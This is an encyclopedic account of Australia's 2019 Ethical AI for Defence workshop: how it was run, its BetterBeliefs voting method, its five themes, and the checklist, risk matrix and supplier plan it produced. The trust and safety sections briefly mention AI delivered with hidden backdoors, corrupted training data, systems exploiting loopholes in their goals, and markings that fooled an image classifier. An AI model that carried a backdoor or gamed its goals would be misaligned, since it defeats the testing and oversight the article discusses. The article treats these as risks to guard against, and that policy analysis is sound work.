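# The 2019 Ethical AI for Defence workshop in Canberra

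## How the workshop was convened and run in 2019

The Ethical AI for Defence workshop was about how the Australian military could develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) ethically. It took place in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019, and 104 people from 45 organisations attended. Three bodies ran it: Plan Jericho, the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG) and the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre (TAS). Each was part of, or mostly funded by, the Australian Department of Defence and the Australian Defence Force (ADF), together known as Defence.

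*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the workshop. It is known as the 2021 report because Defence released it on 16 February 2021. According to the disclaimer on its cover, all of its contents are the views of participants and stakeholders, not an official Defence position.

### The three organisers

Plan Jericho, now called Jericho Disruptive Innovation, is the innovation programme of the Royal Australian Air Force. It began in 2015, when the air force was bringing a new generation of equipment into service and had to adapt its culture as well as its technology (Australian Department of Defence, 2025). By May 2019, the Australian Department of Defence (2019) was describing it as a project to develop "augmented intelligence", a term for AI that supports human judgement.

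DSTG is Defence's research organisation and, according to the Australian Department of Defence, the country's second-largest national science agency. It published the 2021 report.

TAS was newer. The government announced it in July 2017 as a centre where companies, universities and public research agencies would work together on autonomous systems, which are machines that carry out some tasks without step-by-step human direction. The reason, given in the Australian Department of Defence's *$50 million for Industry and Defence to work together* (2017), was that such machines already worked in mines and factories, but not in the uncertain conditions where militaries operate. The Department's *First Defence Cooperative Research Centre Formed* (2017) lists the founding members as BAE Systems Australia, the weapons company DefendTex, RMIT University, and DSTG on Defence's behalf. All four sent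 people to the Canberra workshop in 2019.

Plan Jericho's staff began developing the idea for a workshop in 2018. AI was moving quickly into the defence sector and, according to Devitt and colleagues, Defence lacked both a good understanding of the ethical issues and a framework for building and operating AI systems. They saw a risk that a military that adopted AI too slowly could fall behind its adversaries, and that one that adopted it too early could cause unintended harm. Plan Jericho wanted experts from several disciplines to work together on these problems, and in early 2019 the three organisations agreed to run the workshop jointly.

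Computerworld, a technology news outlet, instead traced the workshop to a five-year, $9 million study of ethical limits on autonomous weapons, led by Jai Galliott of the Australian Defence Force Academy. Both accounts could be true, since Galliott also co-led the ethics and law work at TAS.

Accounts of the aim differ too. During the event, the Australian Department of Defence (2019) quoted the Chief Defence Scientist, Tanya Monro, as saying that the workshop would derive and analyse ethical principles. A Defence spokesperson told Computerworld that the aim was a uniform position on regulating autonomous weapons and systems, and that the draft principles would lead to a chapter of military doctrine. The 2021 report describes the aim as a practical method for AI projects. It does not propose a single set of principles, because participants had noted that existing sets conflict with one another.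 The difference affects how to judge the organisers' approach, since asking participants to post and vote on claims is a sensible way to collect questions but a much weaker way to settle principles.

### Why military AI needed its own discussion

By 2019 there were many civilian codes of AI ethics. But the ADF also has to obey international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought. According to *Frequently asked questions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), this law protects people who are not fighting, or have stopped, and restricts the weapons and methods that fighters may use. Its central rules include distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires armed forces to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and ICRC guidance is that they may attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the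 expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules govern conduct in a war, while a separate branch of law covers the decision to start one. Devitt and colleagues point out that distinction, proportionality and military necessity have no direct equivalent outside the military, so a code written for banks or hospitals leaves them out.

The law also applies before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires states to check whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Australia carries out these reviews and described its process to other governments in a 2018 working paper listed by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office.

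Article 36 (2016), a British non-profit named after the provision, reported that civil society groups and a few states doubted whether improving national weapons reviews was the best response to autonomous weapons at that stage.

### Who came, and who did not

The lead planners divided the invitations between them. Wing Commander Michael Gan of Plan Jericho organised the Defence participants, and Kate Devitt, who worked for both DSTG and TAS, organised the academic and scientific participants.

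The 2021 report's list of organisations has 45 entries, including two for DSTG. The army, navy and air force all took part, as did Defence's lawyers and recruiters. People also came from the Attorney-General's Department, the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, and the maritime safety authority. Most of the universities were Australian, but four were from the United States and Canada. Industry participants included BAE Systems, Thales and Boeing's Phantom Works, as well as small Australian makers of drones and robots. The publications Australian Defence Magazine and The Mandarin also attended, as did the International Committee of the Red Cross.

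The listed speakers and facilitators included Larry Lewis, who directed AI work at the Center for Naval Analyses in the United States; the philosophers Seth Lazar, Saba Bazargan and Derek Leben; the data ethicist Ellen Broad; the lawyer Rain Liivoja; and Nikki Coleman, an air force chaplain. Group Captain Jerome Reid, the director of Plan Jericho, and Jason Scholz, the chief executive of TAS, were also listed. Eight of the 19 people named held a post or a project role with one of the three organisers.

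The 2019 list of organisations includes no group that campaigns against autonomous weapons. SafeGround's *Australia and autonomous weapons* (2025) names the Australian members of Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition seeking a treaty on such weapons. They include Digital Rights Watch, the Medical Association for Prevention of War, Pax Christi Australia, two Quaker bodies and SafeGround itself. None of them is on the workshop list, though the coalition's membership may have changed by 2025. The 2021 report counts "civil society" among those present, and the Red Cross and the Cranlana Centre for Ethical Leadership seem to fit that description best.

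Relations between Galliott and campaigners were already poor. According to Computerworld, the campaigners had called his study "doomed", and Galliott, a former supporter of their cause, had called them "absolute pacifist peaceniks".

The absence of campaigners probably hurt the workshop, because its raw material was whatever participants wrote down. In *Australia’s Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy*, McNabb (2021), writing with SafeGround, complained that the 2021 report did not even mention what campaigners see as the core problem, which is handing decisions over life and death to a machine. A campaigner at one of the tables would almost certainly have posted that concern.

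### Eight contexts and four sessions

The organisers offered participants eight "contexts", each with examples, instead of a definition of AI or of autonomous systems. Each context had its own table. This was partly to stop the discussion from fixing on autonomous weapons alone, and partly to find out whether different uses of AI deserve different ethical treatment.

| Context | What it covers | Examples given to participants |
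|---|---|---|
| Force application | Offensive missions | Autonomous weapons; telling combatants from non-combatants |
| Force protection | Countering threats to one's own forces | Close-in defensive weapons; decoys; cyber defence |
| Force sustainment | Supporting forces in the field | Resupply vehicles; predicting casualty rates |
| Situational understanding | Interpreting events and likely actions | Recognising objects in video; monitoring social media |
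| Personnel | Recruiting, training and keeping people | Posting and promotion; performance management |
| Enterprise logistics | Supply and maintenance away from the front | Automated warehouses; predictive maintenance |
| Business process improvement | Other administration | Policy chatbots; record-keeping |
| Other | Anything left over | None |

The planners started from the six "warfighting functions" in ADF doctrine. They kept three, split the function covering force generation and sustainment into four contexts, folded force projection into sustainment, and dropped command. Devitt and colleagues admit that dropping command was "somewhat controversial", since there was significant evidence that AI would affect it more than any other function. The planners left it out because command overlaps with all the other functions, so a separate table would have duplicated the other tables' work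 and confused people without a military background. Command was later included as one of the twenty topics in the 2021 report.

Talks alternated with four working sessions. In the first, Tristan Perez of TAS classified decisions by whether they involve one decision-maker or several, and a single choice or a sequence of them. Firing a particular weapon at a hostile target is a single choice by one decision-maker, while pursuit and evasion between two aircraft involves a sequence of choices by opposing decision-makers. Wing Commander Julian Tattersall then explained the constitutional and statutory limits on military decisions. Each table had to think of decisions in its context that people and AI might share, find an ethical problem in one of them, look for evidence online and write a hypothesis.

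Fiona Kerr of the Neurotech Institute opened the second session with a briefing on human factors, meaning the cognitive and social influences on how people work with machines. Participants then repeated the exercise at their tables with those influences in mind. The third session covered civilian AI ethics. Leben summarised reviews that compared dozens of published codes, and asked participants to look for evidence against the established principles and to try out hypotheses based on different moral theories. In the fourth session, a wrap-up, the organisers showed the results so far and urged people to keep contributing.

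A journalist who sat at one of the tables recalls, in Australian Defence Magazine's *Ethical technology*, published that September, a group on logistics and health that found the logistics fairly well understood and the health questions much less clear. One question concerned a drone that evacuates the wounded, with software using body sensors to choose who goes first. Another, which the magazine retold in 2021, was whom a health monitoring system should tell, and when, if it detects a deployed soldier's pregnancy before the soldier knows of it.

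### How BetterBeliefs worked

Participants at each table recorded their ideas on BetterBeliefs, a website that works rather like Reddit. In the workshop, a hypothesis was a simple claim that a reasonable person could accept or reject. The organisers gave an example unrelated to war, that dogs ought to be the only companion animals allowed in the cabin on domestic flights. The organisers encouraged wording such as "ought", "never" or "in some cases", and told people to post claims they doubted or even disbelieved, so a hypothesis on the site was not necessarily its author's opinion.

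The process ran as follows.

1. A participant chose a context and posted a hypothesis with a title and some detail.
2. The participant attached evidence for or against it: a web link, with a short argument for why the link mattered. Anything from Wikipedia to a peer-reviewed paper was acceptable.
3. Other participants voted the hypothesis up or down.
4. They also rated each item of evidence out of five stars, and could add evidence of their own on either side.
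5. The software turned the votes into a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, and the evidence into a weight of evidence. Good supporting evidence raises this second score, refuting evidence lowers it, and it has no upper limit.

The site opened in July, first to the organisers and key stakeholders and then to everyone invited, and stayed open until 31 August. A live leaderboard showed the standings for a best contributor prize. The quality of a person's evidence, as judged by others, counted for 50 per cent of the points, the quantity for 30 per cent, and rating other people's evidence for 20 per cent.

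Of the 104 attendees, 56 used the site. They posted 84 hypotheses and 227 pieces of evidence, rated evidence 637 times and cast 964 votes. Devitt and colleagues call the data "patchy (as expected)" and note that it contains nothing from the speakers.

To count towards the results, a hypothesis had to pass four tests:

- a weight of evidence above 7
- a degree of belief above 0.8
- more than 2 items of evidence
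- more than 11 contributors

The 2021 report describes degree of belief as the share of voters who agreed with a hypothesis. With 12 voters, a hypothesis passes if 10 agreed (0.83) but fails if 9 did (0.75).

The actual threshold may have been slightly higher. Devitt, Pearce and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Bayesian social platform for inclusive and evidence-based decision making* that the software starts from uncertainty and moves further from it as votes come in, rather than using the plain share of votes in favour, so a handful of votes can never produce complete confidence. They did not publish the formula, but their sample of earlier data shows five votes out of five scoring 0.9 rather than 1.0. Adding one to the votes in favour and two to the total reproduces all nine rows of that sample. By that rule, 10 votes out of 12 would score 11/14, or 0.79, which fails, so the hypothesis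 would have needed 11 votes.

The two counting tests were also stricter than they look. They required at least 3 items of evidence and at least 12 contributors, while the average hypothesis had 2.7 items and 11.5 votes. (Contributors and voters are not quite the same, since people who only rated evidence seem to count as contributors too.) One more item of evidence or one more contributor could therefore decide whether an ordinary hypothesis passed, so the filter measured attention as well as merit.

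Whoever runs BetterBeliefs sets the cut-offs with sliders rather than deriving them from a theory. The platform's designers accept that a decision-maker may choose them by looking at how many hypotheses pass. The 2021 report lists its four cut-offs without giving a reason for them.

### How much weight the results can bear

The organisers justified the workshop's format with Bayesian epistemology, the view that beliefs come in degrees and should strengthen or weaken with the evidence. This approach favours many contributors with different backgrounds who judge independently of one another. The workshop achieved a good range of backgrounds, except for campaigners. Independence is more doubtful, because people sat at tables of four to eight, discussed a problem together and then voted on a site designed to show them which hypotheses were ahead. Devitt and colleagues themselves list conformity,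 the habit of voting for whatever is already popular, among the behaviours to watch for on the platform.

Before the workshop, the organisers loaded the site with hypotheses adapted from *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of principles from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international engineering body. Afterwards they compared the workshop's results with several published frameworks, including that one. Four of the eight IEEE principles (effectiveness, transparency, accountability and awareness of misuse) appear almost word for word among the workshop's twenty topics. They may well belong there, but because the organisers had supplied hypotheses adapted from the IEEE principles, the match does not independently confirm either list. The 2021 report does not separate the 84 hypotheses into those the organisers supplied and those participants thought of.

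In the organisers' defence, they disclosed the seeding, and the tool is meant to be used that way. According to the OECD's *BetterBeliefs*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, decision-makers should start by adding varied hypotheses and evidence to the site. People tend not to contribute to an empty page. The comparison also showed that the two topics under law, one on protected symbols and surrender and the other on de-escalation, had no equivalent in the other frameworks, which the seeding cannot explain. But the organisers' own ideas may have influenced these topics too. They had invited speakers to steer discussion towards evidence they had published, and the passage on protected symbols draws on a 2018 proposal by Scholz and Galliott for weapons that recognise a red cross and call off the strike.

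Devitt and colleagues say they formed the topics by combining the hypotheses that survived the vote with existing ethical frameworks and further consultation with "key Defence stakeholders", namely DSTG, the ADF and TAS. Two of those three had organised the workshop. The twenty topics, and the five themes that group them, are best read as the organisers' synthesis of what participants contributed rather than a count of participants' views.

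Devitt led the development of BetterBeliefs, the software used at the workshop, at Queensland University of Technology, which owns the intellectual property. Devitt was also chief executive of the company that held a licence to use it. The 2021 report discloses this in a two-page declaration. Devitt told a supervisor about the platform on joining DSTG in November 2018, got approval from DSTG's commercialisation office to use it at the workshop, and informed the participants. Defence paid nothing for the trial, and a colleague at the company handled the agreement and any commercial enquiries.

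That deals with the money fairly well, though a free trial can still be worth something to a young company. The 2021 report's first author was still describing the performance of a tool they had designed. The catalogue entry now lists the workshop as a case study.

The results still have some value despite these limitations, and the authors made only modest claims for them. They describe the findings as the product of "a single workshop only", not an exhaustive review. They also say that many of the ideas they left out may prove valid, and they recommend more workshops.

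### An observer's view

On 20 August 2019, while the site was still open, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank that had sent people to the workshop, published an attendee's impressions on its commentary site, The Strategist. *Ethical AI for Defence* (2019) described a general mood that the ethical issues were "significant but manageable", which the writer found unsurprising given who had sponsored the meeting. A few participants doubted that AI had any value, and some of the philosophers seemed mainly interested in inventing ever more elaborate versions of the trolley problem, the thought experiment about whom a runaway tram should hit.

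The article suggested separating the questions by size. It said society as a whole should answer whether autonomous weapons make leaders more willing to go to war, while Defence as an organisation should work out how to keep staff skilled enough to overrule a machine. Someone building software to distribute supplies has smaller problems and can solve them without waiting for answers to the larger questions.

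This seemed feasible because participants broadly agreed on the kind of AI they were discussing. The organisers had not defined AI, but according to the article, participants took it to mean narrow AI, or systems built for particular problems. They thought general AI, with abilities like those of a person, was a long way off. One presenter remarked that for fifty years forecasters had said it was forty years away.

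## What participants concluded about responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability

The 2021 report sorts the workshop's results into five themes, each phrased as a question. Devitt and colleagues chose questions because participants thought existing principles conflicted, rested on different justifications, and needed a clear method behind them to have any effect. In the accompanying brochure, Devitt and colleagues advise project managers to reduce ethical risk by asking questions about the AI they are developing.

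| Theme | Topics | What the theme asks |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Command; education | Who answers for what AI does |
| Governance | Confidence; effectiveness; human factors; integration; resilience; scope; transparency | How people keep control of AI |
| Trust | Authority pathway; data subjects; misuse and risks; safety; sovereign capability; supply chain; test and evaluation | What would justify trusting AI |
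| Law | De-escalation; protected symbols and surrender | How to use AI within the law |
| Traceability | Accountability; explainability | How to keep a record of what AI does |

Others saw the same confusion but still wrote principles. The Defense Innovation Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, complained in its 2019 proposal, *AI Principles*, that many existing sets had raised more questions than they answered, and then proposed five new principles. In 2022 Jai Galliott, who had spoken in Canberra, proposed eleven for armed forces with Cappuccio and Wyatt in *Taming the Killer Robot*. Questions have the advantage that they cannot contradict one another. But a project team that answers a question badly has still answered it, so a reviewer can object more clearly when the team has breached a principle.

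Readers cannot always tell participants' views from those of Devitt and colleagues. The authors introduce many claims with phrases like "participants felt", and those presumably came from the workshop. Most other claims have a citation, but participants had posted links too, so a citation does not show who had the idea. The authors must have added the claims that cite work from 2020, because the workshop's website closed in August 2019.

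### Responsibility

Under Australian military doctrine, commanders are accountable for what they do and fail to do. Participants asked who is really in command when software shapes a decision. It might be the people who coded the algorithm, the person who bought it, the person who deployed it or the person who relied on it.

One suggestion was to spread legal and ethical responsibility across everyone who causally contributed to the decision, an idea Devitt and colleagues trace to the philosopher Luciano Floridi. They mention strict liability, which can make people liable without proof of fault, as one way to do this. This would help when nobody did anything clearly wrong, but they leave the question of how much responsibility each person should bear to future research.

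Participants argued by analogy that officers who will manage AI need to understand it, just as Defence teaches officers about human behaviour and cognition so that they can lead people. Education also matters because it seems unfair to blame commanders for AI behaviour they could not have foreseen. The authors add that some machine learning systems can completely overwrite their original code as they learn. Training usually changes a model's numerical settings, not its program code, but either way a commander's knowledge of the system can go out of date.

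The workshop report also warns that an operator may take the blame for a failure of the whole system. It borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas in a moral crumple zone the nearest human protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that designers had given them misleading instruments and managers had ignored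 recurring faults.

Devitt and colleagues suggested that Defence study a similar question in the case of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The case ended in 2023, when the backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to Billeaud and Snow in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. The plea is a weak answer to the debate over who was to blame, because the driver's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, and a plea agreement does not establish how much the company contributed. Gizmodo's *Human Pleads Guilty in First Ever Self-Driving Pedestrian Death* nevertheless treated it as an answer.

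Researchers still disagree about how to divide responsibility. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes the question as unresolved even for military software that only advises. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw an AI system that limited them to six, four, two or one possible interventions. They judged the AI and its developer no more responsible when they had one option than when they had six. People with almost no choice may therefore not consider the responsibility of others, such as the developer.

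### Governance

The 2021 report's main answer on control came from the Australian government, not from participants. In 2019 Australia submitted a paper on its "system of control" to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, as Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* records. The system has nine stages:

1. Legal and policy framework
2. Design and development
3. Testing, evaluation and review
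4. Acceptance, training and certification
5. Pre-deployment selection
6. Weapon use parameters
7. Pre-deployment certification and training
8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force
9. After-action evaluation

Sanders (2024), in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, explains the idea with the example of a rifle, where pulling the trigger is only the last of many controls. Before a soldier fires it, a government has decided to buy it, testers have checked that it works, the soldier has learned to use it, and commanders have set rules on when to shoot.

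Sanders writes that, with suitable design and limits on deployment, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully kill without human intervention after the decision to deploy it. Proportionality is harder to assess, because the military value of a strike and the danger to civilians depend on the time and place. Sanders suggests that designers or commanders could prevent the weapon from striking where it cannot assess those factors.

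Sanders also finds gaps in the stages. They mostly describe what a modern military already does, so adopting them takes little effort but may change little. They also do not specify how well a machine must perform. Testers can count how often a bullet hits a target at a given distance, but for an autonomous weapon someone has to decide how reliably it must recognise a target and how reliably it must abort when something else enters the danger area. People at each stage may also assume that someone else is dealing with the law. Nobody might then feel responsible before an accident, and the operator could easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame afterwards.

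Devitt and colleagues argue that the common proposal to keep a human "in the loop", with a person making the final decision, does not guarantee safety. People err both by acting and by failing to act, and complex machines can confuse them even when they have plenty of time. When a system usually works, its users may never learn its limits, and their own skills may fade. Some attacks also arrive faster than a person can react, so automatic countermeasures against them work better without a human in the loop.

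That last argument is convincing for defence against an incoming missile, but much less so for an attack on a building, where there may be hours to decide. The other arguments support giving people better information and training as much as they support removing them. Participants warned against relying on AI too much or too little, and thought that full autonomy required more reliability than anyone had achieved by 2019. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still treats how much to rely on AI as a central problem in defence, and warns that people under stress may hand moral responsibility to a system that merely seems objective.

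Participants wanted developers to demonstrate a system's effectiveness through experiments, simulations and limited live trials before deployment. They also thought that combining AI with human decision-making could make decisions more robust, and that designers should account for psychology and fatigue. The authors report that some information about what a machine is doing helps its operator, but too much can overload them. Participants thought a resilient system should foresee, contain and recover from abnormal situations, perhaps with a second AI monitoring it for signs of trouble.

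Participants considered whether AI should give a confidence level with its advice. Devitt and colleagues point out that the usual confidence score cannot show whether an object belongs to any of the classes the AI learned.

Suppose that a classifier knows only tanks, trucks and buses. It gives each class a raw score, *z*, and a formula called softmax converts the three scores into values that add up to 1:

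*p*(tank) = exp(*z*₁) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + exp(*z*₃)]

Raw scores of 5, 1 and 0 classify the object as a tank with a confidence of about 0.98. Scores of −5, −9 and −10 give the same result, because only the gaps between the scores matter. The object may match all three classes poorly, but the confidences must still add up to 1, so the classifier could label a tractor as a tank with 98 per cent confidence.

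This follows from the formula, so it applies to a softmax classifier in 2026 as much as in 2019. Developers need a separate check for unfamiliar objects. One cited method, from Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani, runs the same input through a network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Even with such a check, participants were unsure what a commander should do with a figure like 65 per cent, and felt the question needed more work.

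### Trust

Devitt and colleagues present a model in which trust has two parts. Competence covers skills, reliability and experience, while integrity covers motives, honesty and character. People may trust Google Maps to find a route, for example, without trusting Google with their data. They say machines have no integrity of their own, so judgements about integrity concern the people and organisations behind them. Devitt and colleagues offer the model as a way to interpret participants' ideas, not as the only valid account of trust.

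The model is useful because better testing can address only one of its two parts. Participants worried that dependence on overseas suppliers would tie Defence to closed systems and American export controls, and noted that an insecure supply chain could deliver AI with hidden backdoors. A system with either problem could still pass every performance test.

Participants wanted testing to continue throughout design and use, and to include serious attempts by an adversary to defeat the system. Traditional testing requires specifying the right response for every expected condition, but Devitt and colleagues explain that for AI there are far too many conditions to list. Just 20 conditions that can each take ten values produce 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer that tested a billion every second would need more than 3,000 years to test them all. Systems that adapt after testing are even harder to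 assess, because the results apply to an earlier version. Devitt and colleagues concluded that testing could offer only limited guarantees for adaptive systems in unforeseen situations, and that these systems would be difficult to assess in Article 36 reviews.

Militaries are now adopting more general systems than most participants had in mind. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), one new American project is meant to use AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, for work ranging from planning campaigns to executing strikes. An agent that accepts instructions in ordinary language has no fixed list of inputs to test.

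Participants raised hacking and corrupted training data under misuse and risks. They also said Defence should consider how people could contest the use of AI in military decisions, and should tell the public where its approach differs from civilian practice. Under safety, the authors add that a system should not exploit loopholes in its goals and should stay reliable in settings unlike those it was trained in.

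The "data subjects" topic covered Defence's own staff. Participants feared that software could combine an anonymous survey with personnel records to identify who had made a critical comment. They questioned whether the benefit to the organisation justified that risk. This is among the more practical concerns in the 2021 report because it involves no advanced weapon and could arise in an ordinary human resources office.

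Devitt and colleagues' main example of how AI might help a commander comes under "authority pathway". In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after the ship's crew mistook the Airbus A300 for an F-14 fighter. The ship was fighting off speedboats, and its commander believed a coordinated attack was under way. The airliner had left 20 minutes late and did not answer the ship's calls. Devitt and colleagues suggest AI could have combined the evidence and shown the commander how likely the aircraft was to be civilian.

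The ship's computers correctly showed a civilian transponder signal and a climbing aircraft, but some of the crew remembered a military signal, and the crew reported that the aircraft was descending. Better software would have helped only if it had led a commander under attack to doubt the crew, and in time. The paper acknowledges both conditions. The case supports presenting contrary evidence more clearly more than it supports cleverer analysis.

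### Law

Participants argued that AI could recognise protected symbols, such as the red cross and red crescent, and signs of surrender. The examples cited are the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and several attacks on hospitals in Yemen by the Saudi-led coalition. The hospitals had reported their locations, but the attackers mistook them for military targets.

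*Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (Galliott and Scholz, 2018) had already proposed "minimally just" AI, or MinAI, for this purpose. People choose the target as usual. The weapon then looks for protected objects or behaviour in the target area, and calls off the strike if it finds any that are unexpected. The paper contrasts this with "maximally just" AI, which would work out everything that is ethically permissible, including whether an attack is proportionate. MinAI needs a much shorter list of rules and never selects a target. If it misses a hospital, the result is no worse than with an ordinary weapon, provided people do not become less careful because they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes.

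An obvious objection is that enemies will paint red crosses on their vehicles. Devitt and colleagues note that armed groups in Iraq and Afghanistan have used ambulances as bombs. Galliott and Scholz reply that faking a protected symbol is perfidy, a form of treachery forbidden by the law of war, and that investigators could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. The legal ban will not deter people who already break the law. Their better reply is that the weapon responds only to *unexpected* symbols, so commanders who have identified a fake can account for it before ordering the strike.

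An enemy might also alter a real symbol so that software cannot read it. In one experiment that Galliott and Scholz discuss, subtle markings made an image classifier misread stop signs as speed limit signs every time. Another team then found that the markings did not fool a system that first locates the sign in a full scene. Galliott and Scholz find this encouraging but say more research is needed.

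MinAI would probably prevent some terrible mistakes, and the targeting software Athena AI later adopted the idea of recognising protected objects. But MinAI would do little for civilians without a protective symbol, such as a family in an unmarked house, and most civilians do not carry one.

The other legal topic was de-escalation. Participants thought AI could give commanders a better understanding of a conflict and that uncrewed systems could lower the stakes, since shooting down a drone kills nobody on board. The authors' example is Donald Trump's decision in June 2019 to call off a strike on Iran after it shot down an American drone. Trump said about 150 deaths would not have been proportionate. His account of a single decision is weak evidence, and the same reasoning could make states more willing to send drones into dangerous places or to shoot at them.

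### Traceability

Participants wanted organisations to be able to "rewind" a decision after a bad or unlikely outcome, to see what happened and learn from it. That requires records of the AI's training, testing and assumptions, as well as the training and expertise of the people involved. Australian law already requires government departments to keep records of certain decisions, and Devitt and colleagues thought the Archives Act or similar laws would probably cover decisions by AI. They add that even a good decision can turn out badly when it is made under uncertainty.

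On explainability, participants discussed the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The aircraft's MCAS software could push its nose down automatically, and the authors say that operators and testing authorities did not know enough about the system. Boeing could have explained MCAS, because it was conventional software rather than a learning system with untraceable reasoning. The case mainly shows that organisations have to pass on what they know. Research into explaining complex models, which the authors also discuss, would not have solved that problem. The authors also warn, citing work from 2020, that explanations can make users less sceptical and so more likely to accept a machine's mistakes.

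On accountability, participants wanted evidence that experts could examine and that affected people could understand well enough to challenge a decision. They did not settle whether the developer, the user or the system should provide it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with emergency response, usefully adds that logs should record what operators could see when they approved a decision, not only that they approved it. Without that detail, even a perfect record could put an operator in the "moral crumple zone", where they are blamed for a failure they had little control over.

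### Comparison with other frameworks

In an appendix, Devitt and colleagues compare the five themes with published frameworks, including the American board's principles and the Australian government's civilian ones.

| Theme | US defence principles | Australian civilian principles |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Responsible | Human, social and environmental wellbeing; human-centred values |
| Governance | Governable | Transparency and explainability |
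| Trust | Equitable; reliable | Reliability and safety; fairness; privacy protection and security; contestability |
| Law | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Traceability | Traceable | Accountability |

The match is closer with the American principles than with the Australian ones, where wellbeing is an odd answer to the question of who is responsible. But the authors may have adapted their headings to fit the American principles. The Defense Innovation Board published these at the end of October 2019, two months after the workshop's website closed, and some cross-references in the 2021 report still use "Governable" as the name of the governance section. The appendix also lists a twenty-first topic, "Empowerment", that is missing from the main text. These look like traces of earlier drafts, so the similarity is weak evidence that two groups reached the same conclusions independently.

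The civilian frameworks have no equivalent for law because they do not need rules about attacks and surrender. The absence is more surprising in a military framework, but the comparison covered only the Defense Innovation Board's list of principles. The Board treated law as the foundation for those principles and discussed the law of war at length before listing them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* (2024) also separates law from ethics, requiring military AI to comply with national and international law and, in addition, to follow five ethical principles.

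The Canberra theme was unusual because both of its topics are proposals for using AI to make armed forces behave better, by sparing hospitals or avoiding escalation, rather than legal rules that AI must obey. The twenty topics do not include distinction or proportionality, the rules that the authors describe as special to the military.

The American principles have also lost prominence. The US Department of Defense adopted all five in February 2020, as reported in the U.S. Army's *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics*. The department's January 2026 strategy does not mention the ethical use of AI, Defense One reported, and it orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

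## The tools for Defence projects and their first trials

During and after the workshop, participants agreed that Defence and its suppliers needed a practical method for developing AI. In response, the organisers proposed three tools: a checklist, a risk matrix and a plan that suppliers would write. Defence Connect's *Findings from review into ethical AI use in Defence released* credited the tools to participants, but Devitt and colleagues say the organisers developed them. Participants' votes did help to shape the twenty topics.

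Developers already had to document technical risks. Devitt and colleagues wanted them to do the same for ethical risks, so that they would notice problems early, put someone in charge of each and be accountable for how they dealt with them.

### The checklist

The checklist has six parts:

1. Describe the military context in which the AI will operate.
2. Explain the types of decision it will support.
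3. Explain how it will work with human operators, and how the team will guard against misuse.
4. Explain which ethical frameworks the team will use.
5. Employ experts to guide development.
6. Use suitable methods to check that the system meets its specification and does what its users need.

Much of this reuses material from the workshop. For the first two parts, Devitt and colleagues refer teams to the eight contexts and to Tristan Perez's classification of decisions. They suggest hiring experts in military ethics, law, human factors, decision science and data science.

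The fourth part is the weakest. The suggested frameworks are published sets of principles, such as the Australian civilian ones and the American defence ones. A team may choose whichever set suits its design, even though participants had complained that such sets conflict.

A team could also complete the checklist truthfully and still build something unacceptable, because no answer counts as wrong and nobody has to approve the result. The checklist is adequate for starting a discussion early in a project, but completing it is not evidence that a system is ethical.

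### The risk matrix

Each row of the Ethical AI Risk Matrix covers one project activity. The eight columns list the activity, the ethical issue, the risk, the planned actions, the timeline, the intended outcome, the person responsible and the current status. Devitt and colleagues give a sample row about unjust bias in an algorithm. The risk is "High", the team will evaluate and reduce the bias over two quarters, "Stakeholder #1" is responsible, and the work is 50 per cent complete.

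This risk matrix is closer to a list of tasks than to what engineers often mean by the term, a grid that combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Its most useful columns are probably those for a name and a date, since they make it harder for people to assume that someone else is dealing with a problem.

The risk column is less satisfactory because teams are supposed to estimate the risk that ignoring an issue poses to the *project's objectives*, not to anyone the system might harm. The two risks often coincide. A weapon that hits a hospital, for example, harms people and also fails as a project. But even in the sample row, the stated benefit of reducing bias is less risk to the project, for example through greater "stakeholder buy-in", rather than fairer treatment.

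### The plan for suppliers

The Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP) is a longer document for riskier projects. Devitt and colleagues drafted it as a data item description, which tells a defence contractor what a required document must contain. The contractor would describe what the AI does, which decisions it makes or supports, how it works with operators and how its design prevents misuse. The plan would also cover:

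- the ethical frameworks and experts behind the design
- the contractor's methods for answering the five theme questions
- the stages of design at which legal and ethical tests will take place
- the training that operators and maintenance staff will need
- the supervision of subcontractors

Defence would use the plan to track the contractor's progress and prepare for its own work, including the Article 36 review of a new weapon. The plan is the strongest of the three tools because a supplier can ignore advice more easily than a contract.

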